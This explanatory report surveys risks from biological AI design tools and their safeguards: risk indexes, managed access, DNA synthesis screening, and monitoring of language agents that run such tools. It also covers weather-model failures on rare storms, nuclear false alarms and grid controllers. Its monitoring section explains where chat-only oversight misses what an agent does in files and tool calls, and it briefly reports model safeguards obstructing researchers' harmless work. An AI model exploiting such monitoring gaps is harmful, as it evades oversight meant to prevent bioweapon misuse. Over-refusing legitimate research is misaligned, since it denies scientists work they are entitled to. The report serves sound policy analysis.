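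Missing data are an obstacle even for experts. Biologists have plenty of gene sequences and protein structures, but most of their other data are scattered and inconsistent. AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that uses a standard format and is checked by specialists. According to the National Academies committee, no comparable resource existed for learning how to design a virus with chosen effects. The committee therefore suggested watching for new datasets as an early sign of new capabilities. Such monitoring would work less well if the data were private. Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, credits large gains in performance partly to unpublished data.

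Testing is another obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may pose no risk. Someone has to make the molecule to find out. A drug company can then run clinical trials to learn whether a design works in people, but a hostile group could hardly do that in secret.

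Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out. Sandbrink's examples include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme had a trained virologist and access to relevant written protocols. The programme probably failed at important steps because its staff lacked practical skill. The much larger Soviet and Iraqi programmes had the different problem of coordinating big teams and passing on knowledge while keeping the work secret.

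Recent experiments with language models suggest that AI helps less with laboratory work than with computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are not directly comparable, and according to a later analysis, the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated. Neither study measured the effect of a design tool on an expert.

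A lack of laboratory skill mainly holds back beginners. A well-funded state programme can hire experienced staff and buy equipment, though past programmes still made serious mistakes. Such programmes are probably limited more by missing data and the difficulty of testing.

Automation could weaken both. Teran describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories. Such laboratories can repeat particular procedures but cannot yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher can. The experts Teran interviewed expect that within two to five years, systems will design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle. These systems would produce their own training data and could make human laboratory skill less important.

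### The Global Risk Index

Evo 2 is one of more than a thousand biological AI tools. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to identify the tools that most needed attention. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment planning. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107) and chose 57 advanced ones for detailed assessment.

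The study scored each of the 57 tools on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores into a rating.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. Developers cannot recall a tool once they have released it this way. But the percentage is partly a result of the scoring, because availability counts towards the rating and makes an open tool more likely to be rated Red. The sample is also so small that reclassifying one open tool as closed would lower the share by almost eight percentage points.

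Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers did not seem to be restricting the more worrying tools more tightly than the rest.

The Index relies on a literature-based assessment, in which researchers look for published evidence of dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends that governments carry out such assessments regularly. Chatbot testers usually use red-teaming instead, in which they try to get a system to do something harmful and can compare its answers with existing knowledge. A realistic test of a biological tool might mean creating a new hazard from the tool's design to see whether it works, which GovAI considers too dangerous and too expensive.

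Published work can show what a tool's developers have demonstrated, how mature the tool is and who can obtain it, which is enough to decide which tools to examine first. It cannot show whether a hostile user would get a working design, how much time the tool would save compared with older methods, or how likely anyone is to try. A Red rating is a reason to investigate a tool further, but it is very weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. A score for a single tool also may not reflect what several tools could do together.

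Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings either, because the Index does not name the 57 tools. The omission is sensible, and Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret it as a deliberate attempt to avoid helping people who might misuse the tools.

The ratings will also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a successor, a continuously updated platform described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. RAND plans to use automated searches to find new tools and a language model to read their technical descriptions, so that experts can concentrate on the most worrying ones. RAND will publish summaries and give trusted governments more detailed assessments. A separate calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their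 own tools, though RAND does not intend it to certify that a tool is safe.

The observatory should notice new tools sooner, but it will still depend heavily on what developers publish. Companies such as Isomorphic Labs and Nabla do not give outsiders access to their latest models. As Teran points out, this may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to know what those models can do.

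## Controls on biological design tools, and language agents that operate them

Chatbot developers prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests and by running filters on what users type and what the models write. Few developers of biological design tools do anything similar. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey by the research institute Epoch AI, found that among models with any safeguards, 95% of the leading language models had such filters, but only 6% of the biology-specific models did.

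### Why chatbot safeguards don't carry over

A design tool typically receives a sequence or a molecular structure with no explanation of what the user wants it for, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer could submit the same input. Whoever runs the tool can reject inputs that match known dangerous organisms, but that also blocks the vaccine researcher.

The output of a biological design tool is also hard to judge. A filter can recognise written instructions for making a poison, but even a specialist can't tell what a protein would do by reading its design, a string of perhaps several hundred letters. Software can estimate the protein's properties, but confirming them requires laboratory work.

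Governments have also tried to identify risky language models by the amount of computing power used to train them. John Halstead, writing for GovAI, doubts that this would work well for biological tools, because they vary so much in design and purpose. Epoch AI's survey supports his view, since it found that the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the computation of frontier language models, and that progress seemed to depend more on good data. A threshold set at the scale of the leading chatbots would miss all of these tools, while a much lower one would catch the largest, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

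Voluntary agreements are also harder to arrange for biological models than for chatbots, because a handful of companies make the leading chatbots, while universities produce most of the published biological models. Halstead adds that biologists have a strong tradition of open publication, and that strict rules in one country might push developers to another.

### Assessing tools without creating a hazard

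Red-teaming a design tool could itself create a hazard because, according to Halstead, the testers would be looking for dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet. People who test chatbots mostly want to know whether the chatbot can give a beginner dangerous knowledge that experts already have.

Halstead therefore prefers a review of published evidence, like the one the Global Risk Index has since carried out. Officials would first list the dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk each would create, then check which existing tools have them. The reviewers would discover nothing new, so the review should add little risk. Halstead would still keep the results confidential because they could draw attention to dangerous information.

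The main weakness of this approach is that it covers only tools that developers have already released. A worrying result can still help officials decide where to fund safeguards or tighten other controls. Halstead accepts that governments may eventually need to approve especially risky tools before publication, which would require a way to judge them before there is any literature to review.

### How many tools have safeguards

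Some policy work cites the figure that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It traces back to *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a short 2025 Epoch AI post by Villalobos and Atanasov. They describe a dataset of "over 360 models", fewer than 3% of which had safeguards, and don't mention the number 375. They also count risk evaluations as safeguards, along with data filtering, refusals and access controls, so a tool could qualify without anything that would stop a user.

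Epoch AI's larger and more informative 2026 survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had a documented safeguard. Over half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2. Among the other models surveyed, 1.4%, or fewer than 20, had a documented safeguard.

This percentage is probably slightly too low. The researchers used a language model to extract information from the papers and checked every reported safeguard by hand, but for most of the biological tools they did not check for safeguards that the language model had missed. The percentage also makes the situation look worse than it is, because most biological tools pose little risk and don't need safeguards. The share among the most hazardous tools would be more useful. Epoch AI has removed the details of safeguards from its public database and gives them only to people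 with a legitimate interest.

### Leaving data out of training

Developers can act earliest when they choose the training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data for its openly released version, as Evo 2's developers did with human viruses. About a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards, or roughly six models, use this method.

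A model that has seen no examples from a family of viruses should be worse at designing or predicting anything related to them. Unlike an identity check, leaving those examples out of the training data affects everyone who uses the model, including people who download it anonymously. It also affects scientists working on vaccines against the same viruses.

Data exclusion works only if every developer of a capable tool does it, and much of the data remains public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal from RAND's Steph Guerra to restrict the data itself. Only legitimate scientists would have access to the datasets most easily misused, and other biological data would stay open. Drug companies already guard their data for commercial reasons, so the proposal would mainly change practice at universities and research institutes. Axios notes that the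 restrictions would slow science.

Researchers have found that excluding data from training and building safeguards into individual tools each give incomplete protection. Developers therefore have reason to control who uses a tool as well as what it learns.

### Managed access

Managed access means giving users more or less access to a tool depending on the tool's risk and the user's verified identity and purpose. The most detailed proposal is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. It sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes between releasing the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and offering it through an application programming interface (API). With an API, users send inputs and receive results while the model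 stays on the developer's server.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

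Keeping the model on a server lowers the requirements by one level, because the developer can monitor how people use it and keep its safeguards in place. An API can also widen access, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skill to run a large model themselves but could use one through a well-designed website.

A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new experiments on them, would be at level 4. Carter and Butchello raise the rating of tools that use new experimental data, produce designs unlike anything in nature, or work across many kinds of organism. They want developers to consider the level before training a model, while they can still plan how to release it.

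Checks on users become stricter as the risk increases. An institutional email address might be enough to show that a user is legitimate. A user who also needs a reason for using the tool might have to show identification and evidence of scientific work, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer might look at grant documents or contact one of the user's colleagues who knows the research.

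Some developers already restrict access to a model's weights more tightly than use of the model. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's server, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

These checks work best against people with no scientific credentials. But trained biologists could do the most with a design tool, and one with a university post would easily pass many of the checks. A state weapons programme could presumably supply credentials too. Managed access would still make anonymous use harder and leave a record of who had the tool, which might deter some people.

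The checks could also exclude legitimate users. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A university group whose students leave every few years may also struggle to maintain even a simple registration system, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms that would handle access for many tools.

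### Logging

A developer who hosts a model can record what each user submits and receives. Even a count of queries can reveal unusual behaviour, and the developer might run further identity checks on a very heavy user. Software can also flag a request related to a high-risk pathogen, particularly if the tool's normal users would have little reason to make one. The developer can then contact the user or withhold the result. Some participants in Carter and Butchello's project suggested involving the police in serious cases.

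Logs help with investigations after an incident, and they can reveal a pattern that no single query would. They are less useful for judging the purpose of a query, because they contain mostly sequences and numbers. Carter and Butchello say many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

Logging is also impossible when people run a model on their own computers. In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of models were available solely through an API. Weights were available for only 23% of the models, code for running them for 58%, and training data for 46%. This is a more mixed picture than Halstead's description of a field where the vast majority of leading tools are open source. For the many tools already in circulation, the next chance for a check comes when somebody tries to turn a design into a molecule.

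### Synthesis screening

Most laboratories order DNA from specialist manufacturers. In synthesis screening, the manufacturer checks what the customer has ordered and who the customer is. Screening has a large advantage over the other controls because it applies whichever tool produced the design, including an open one with no safeguards, and also applies to people who used no AI.

Screening has gaps in coverage and can miss unfamiliar designs. Halstead noted that some companies didn't screen their orders. He also expected design tools to make screening harder, because a new hazard might not resemble any known one, and argued that screening would have to improve along with the tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, upgraded screening software can already detect some AI-altered sequences of concern, but it will need continual updating.

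In the United States, the main proposal to make screening compulsory is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, or S.3741. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to issue rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. That includes foreign companies with American customers. The rules would require these sellers to:

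- screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern
- verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose
- be able to share information about suspicious orders through a central system that protects customers' privacy
- undergo audits, including unannounced tests in which somebody tries to get a dangerous order accepted

Violations could cost an individual up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000. The bill also tries to limit the burden on research. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and sellers could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

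The bill partly addresses the problem of new designs. The government would have to review the rules at least every two years, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work on models that predict what a sequence does, which could in principle catch hazards that aren't on the list. But some biosecurity experts want to restrict the biological data these models would need.

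Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. In August, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) described support from both parties and from industry, but listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles. The executive branch has meanwhile issued its own DNA screening policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover other buyers.

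In June 2026, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* called for compulsory rules. S.3741 doesn't separately require manufacturers to keep records, as the letter's title proposes, although auditors could hardly check past orders without them.

National rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins suggests that foreign manufacturers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market, and notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. A state programme that made its own DNA would still avoid commercial screening.

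### When a language agent runs the tool

A language agent can choose and run a design tool for someone who lacks the skill to do so. The user makes the request in ordinary words, even though the tool takes only sequences or structures.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) reports RAND's tests of agents built from seven leading language models, some of them with publicly available weights. The first part tested whether an agent could choose a suitable tool. Of its 61 questions, 32 asked about a tool's function in isolation, and 29 described a biological design project with some potential for harm. The agents could search the web. They answered every question both in their own words and by choosing from a list of 53 tools, and the researchers ran each version three times.

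Many of the models scored around 80% on the isolated questions in both formats. With 53 options, guessing would rarely succeed. All seven models scored lower on the questions about projects. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, but scores also fell noticeably for models that answered nearly everything. Knowing what a tool does was evidently easier than recognising that a particular project needed it.

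In the second part, which consisted of two case studies, agents had to operate real biological tools. This meant navigating the tool's code, recognising what information they needed and carrying out basic steps. The agents could often do this, but most were inconsistent, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might not know what to tell it.

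Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can perform many of the first steps in using these tools and may make them easier for non-experts to use. The researchers simulated users with different amounts of knowledge by varying the instructions, so their results cannot show how much a real beginner would gain. They also made no molecules and did not assess whether the resulting designs would work. The study supports the concern that agents could make the software easier to use, but it provides little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe on either the legal or the global scale.

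Language agents have probably become better at operating tools since the designs of 2025. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that general coding agents have made biological software more accessible than the specialised scientific agents of mid-2025 did. Some experts also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

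An agent also adds a safeguard that the design tool lacks, because the user has to make requests in words and the agent can refuse them. In RAND's tests, models available only through their developers frequently refused risky questions or had them blocked by a filter. Refusals don't stop experts who can run the tool directly, but they do affect beginners, who need the agent and whose abilities it would increase most. Model safeguards also often obstruct researchers' harmless work, according to NTI's interviewees.

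### Monitoring what the agent does

Overseeing an agent that operates biological design tools requires checking its files and tool calls as well as the conversation. A tool call is the message through which the agent starts another program and passes it data. Suppose a user asks an agent to make the protein in an attached file more stable. This is an ordinary request in medicine and industry, and whether it is worrying depends on the protein, which appears in the file and the tool call but not in the chat. A monitor that reads only the chat would miss a dangerous protein. It could also raise an alarm about a vaccine researcher who mentions a dangerous virus but runs only harmless analyses.

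A language agent may take dozens of steps after a single request. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that warning signs may be spread across tool calls, the code an agent runs and the data it opens. It therefore recommends monitoring methods separate from those for chatbots. For riskier work, it suggests developers could also restrict access, require extra authorisation, keep logs and have a person review what the agent is doing.

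The brief also recommends testing agents and biological tools together, since the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. The brief draws on expert opinion and calls its conclusions preliminary, so it is better evidence of AI companies' concerns than of the size of the risk.

A language model that monitors an agent's tool calls can read the agent's plan and code, but it needs specialised screening software to help it interpret the protein or DNA sequences that pass between programs. The agent's developer also sees only the activity that goes through its own systems. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI companies aren't in a position to monitor biological tools in general, and counts DNA synthesis screening among the safeguards needed outside those companies.

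## Forecasting and warning models that are wrong in rare conditions

People who act on forecasts and warnings often have much less time to check a model's output than a DNA manufacturer has to check a design before making the molecule. A hurricane forecast may leave two days for an evacuation, and a missile warning leaves minutes. In both cases, a model turns measurements into a number, such as a wind speed, or a class, such as "missile", and people or machines act on the result.

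A forecast of 39°C looks the same whether the training data held thousands of similar cases or none. Some models also give a probability, but they learned to estimate it from the same data, so it can also be wrong when conditions differ from those in the training data. Examining the network may not help either. In Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, the engineer Avantika Gori says that researchers can't always see how models with millions or billions of parameters generate their predictions.

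Weather forecasting is a good place to measure these silent errors, because the true outcome arrives within days and the archives go back decades.

### How a neural weather model works

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe one such model, FourCastNet, with a single equation:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, described by 20 variables across a global grid. M is the network and θ are its parameters. Each step Δt is six hours, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average error on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Violent storms are rare, so they have little effect on that average.

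A physics-based model uses equations for the motion of air to calculate the next state of the atmosphere. Those equations still hold in a storm stronger than any on record, although the model's approximations may not.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any tropical storm in its training data. They trained five networks on each of five training sets. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. The test set contained 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with central pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa), roughly equivalent to Category 5, the highest class of hurricane.

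| What the researchers removed from the training data | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms throughout the tropics, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms in the western Pacific only | Some skill in the western Pacific |
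| Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The failure appeared in forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. For each training set, the researchers ran an ensemble of 255 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. When the training data included strong storms, almost every forecast had Lee's pressure dropping below 970 hPa. When strong storms were left out, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days. Forecasters normally treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of uncertainty, but they would have seen no such sign here because all 255 forecasts showed a much weaker storm.

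Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Training on strong tropical storms in another ocean helped the model forecast the missing hurricanes. All the training sets included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the hurricanes, but these storms form by a different physical process and didn't help. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but the team tested only FourCastNet, an early model that took relatively little computing power to train.

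### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is an apparent counterexample to the claim that forecasting models are wrong in rare conditions. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026). In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

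Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September the model's predictions of storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% better than the official ones from the center's forecasters, and its predictions of strength were about as good. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. A James Franklin is also a co-author of Google DeepMind's paper, so the comparison may not be fully independent.

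Both findings can be true because the two models had different training data. Google DeepMind trained its model on nearly 5,000 historical storms, including the strongest. A hurricane can be unprecedented for Jamaica and still resemble Pacific typhoons, and Sun and colleagues found that some forecasting skill carries over between oceans. Their experiment removed every comparable storm from the training data, whereas a model forecasting an ordinary hurricane season has usually trained on similar storms. The Google DeepMind model's record is therefore good evidence of how well it forecasts the storms people usually face, but weak evidence of how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any in the archive.

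A storm's path is easier to forecast than its strength because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, but unusual paths can still lead to errors. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

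*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares FGN, a Google DeepMind model, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FGN gave better forecasts of location for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately.

Forecasters can correct an error that recurs every season. ECMWF's AI model underestimated storm winds by almost 29 knots on average in 2025. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second model on the first model's past errors and cut the bias to about 2 knots. All the systems they compared still underestimated the peak of some rapidly strengthening storms.

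### Disagreement about record-breaking weather

At first, studies of record heat, cold and wind seemed to confirm that AI weather models fail in conditions more extreme than their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models on weather from 2020, including 162,751 local heat records. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast records more accurately than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

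Those AI models, however, gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 36°C or 44°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C, which is too low whenever the day reaches 44°C. An ensemble of forecasts can include both temperatures.

AI ensembles have done much better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still scored better on other measures.

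This evidence is strong for ordinary records but weaker for extreme ones. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles had an advantage on heat records, and that this advantage grew at more extreme thresholds. But only 28 observations remained at the most extreme threshold, some probably from the same heatwave. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a much better overall score there than the physics-based ensemble, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, but its error on those 28 observations was about 18% higher than the ensemble's. The paper also notes that a local record may resemble weather the model has learned from elsewhere.

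The choice of score can determine which model ranks higher. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that single-forecast AI models mostly missed records, whereas the physics-based model mostly raised false alarms. A score calculated only on days when a record occurred ignores false alarms, while another common score can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably accept some false alarms to avoid misses, but an official deciding whether to launch missiles would not.

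### Physics-based models as a check

Running several AI models is a limited safeguard. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tend to make mistakes on the same events, possibly because they share training data. A physics-based model is a better check, even where it is less accurate on average, because its errors have partly different causes. A large difference between its forecast and the AI forecasts is a reason to look more closely.

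Disagreement between models doesn't show which forecast is right. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, as the AI model had predicted.

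AI weather models are not fully independent of physics-based ones. Most are trained on archives that a physics-based model helped to produce, and they start from an estimate of current conditions that also relies on one. An error in that estimate can affect both kinds of forecast.

ECMWF put its first AI model into operation in February 2025 and an AI ensemble that July. The AI forecasts typically have errors 5–15% lower than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, but ECMWF still runs both kinds of system. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* describes upgrades to the two systems together.

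If a model missed a hurricane, the deaths could exceed the legal threshold for a catastrophe, since tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years. But none of these studies links any deaths to an AI forecast, and human forecasters still issue the official warnings.

### False alarms in 1983 and 2003

Forecasters can find and correct errors in their storm models because storms arrive every year, but developers of missile-warning systems have never had a real nuclear missile attack to check their systems against. The two cases below show how automated warning systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, although neither involved modern machine learning.

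On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently resembled the heat of rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. All three reasons came from outside the satellite system, which rated its own warning as highly reliable.

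During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both of the Tornado's airmen. In April, a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and its missiles shot the aircraft down, killing the pilot.

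A British inquiry into the first shootdown found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, observed that Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low error rate could produce fatal mistakes.

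### Why almost every alarm is false

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warning. Suppose a detector never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once every 274 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10 million. Nobody knows the true figure, so this one is only for illustration. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

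P(attack | alarm) = p / (p + f(1 − p)) = 0.0000001 / (0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 1%

Here p is the daily chance of an attack and f is the daily false-alarm rate. In 10 million days, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms and one real alarm.

A second detector with the same error rate helps a lot if its false alarms are independent of the first's. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, so about 99.9% of joint alarms would be real. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both detectors, only about 9% of joint alarms would be real. This is why the United States has traditionally sought confirmation from both infrared satellites and ground radar, which detect different physical signs of a launch.

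The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the daily chance of an attack rose to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, an alarm from a single detector would be real about 99% of the time. Officials would have more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, when acting on a false one would also be most likely to start a war.

### AI in nuclear warning

Official statements focus on keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement. A US defence law passed in December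 2024 says AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

None of these commitments bans AI from analysing warning data. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, supported using AI to help commanders process information faster but ruled out letting it make the decision.

The main argument for using AI in missile warning is that leaders have very little time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A model that sorted sensor data quickly could leave officials more time to think. It might also recognise harmless causes that older software mistakes for a launch. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 50%.

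Nobody could confirm such a rate by waiting, because one false alarm in 10 million days is one in more than 27,000 years. Developers would have to rely on test launches and simulations, which may omit the conditions that would fool the model, as clouds fooled the warning system in 1983. An adversary could also create misleading signals on purpose. If military planners responded to the time saved by demanding faster decisions, officials would have no more time to doubt an alarm than before.

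Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person has evidence from outside the model. Petrov had some outside evidence, but the Patriot crews had little besides the system's classification and about a minute to question it. An AI system that compares separate sensors and shows officials where they disagree would be easier to justify than one that combines everything into a single assessment. A false alarm that started a nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe, but no public evidence shows whether AI would make such a false alarm more or less likely.

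## Learned controllers in power grids and other infrastructure

A controller sends commands directly to equipment, so its errors can do damage before anyone notices them. With a warning model, an official can still decide not to act on a mistaken warning. Most controllers follow rules that engineers wrote, but a learned controller follows a policy acquired in training. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that human dispatchers still monitor power grids day and night. Researchers hope that learned controllers can help these dispatchers and perhaps take over some of their decisions.

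### One control cycle

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, present a set of simulated grids for training and testing such controllers. Every five minutes, the controller receives measurements that include each generator's output, the demand for power, and the load on each transmission line as a share of what the line can carry. Suppose one line is at 104% of its capacity. The controller can respond in two ways:

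- It can change the grid's topology, meaning how its parts connect. For example, it can disconnect a line, or move a line from one busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) to another. Power then takes different routes.
- It can redispatch power by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. Cutting the output of wind or solar plants is called curtailment.

Physical limits restrict both kinds of action. Generators can change their output only gradually, and a line that has just been disconnected must stay off for several steps. After the command, power redistributes across the grid. The next measurements show whether the overload is gone and whether another line now has a problem. A month of operation includes about 8,000 of these cycles.

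Topology changes cost almost nothing, whereas redispatch means paying for extra fuel and compensating generator owners. But the number of possible topologies roughly doubles with each extra connection at a substation. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load can be rearranged in 55 ways, and a single substation in the larger simulated grids can have more than 65,000 possible rearrangements. No practical method finds the best arrangement for a large grid. Human operators mostly rely on what has worked before, and a learned controller might find better options.

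### How one overload spreads

Suppose three lines carry 240 megawatts (MW) to a city. The lines are electrically identical, so they share the power equally, but line A has a lower safety limit because it runs through a hotter area.

| Stage | Line A (limit 70 MW) | Line B (limit 100 MW) | Line C (limit 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A disconnects | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| B disconnects | 0 | 0 | 240 |
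| C disconnects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only line A is overloaded at first, and only by 10 MW. When protective equipment disconnects it, its power moves to lines B and C and overloads both. The city soon loses all 240 MW.

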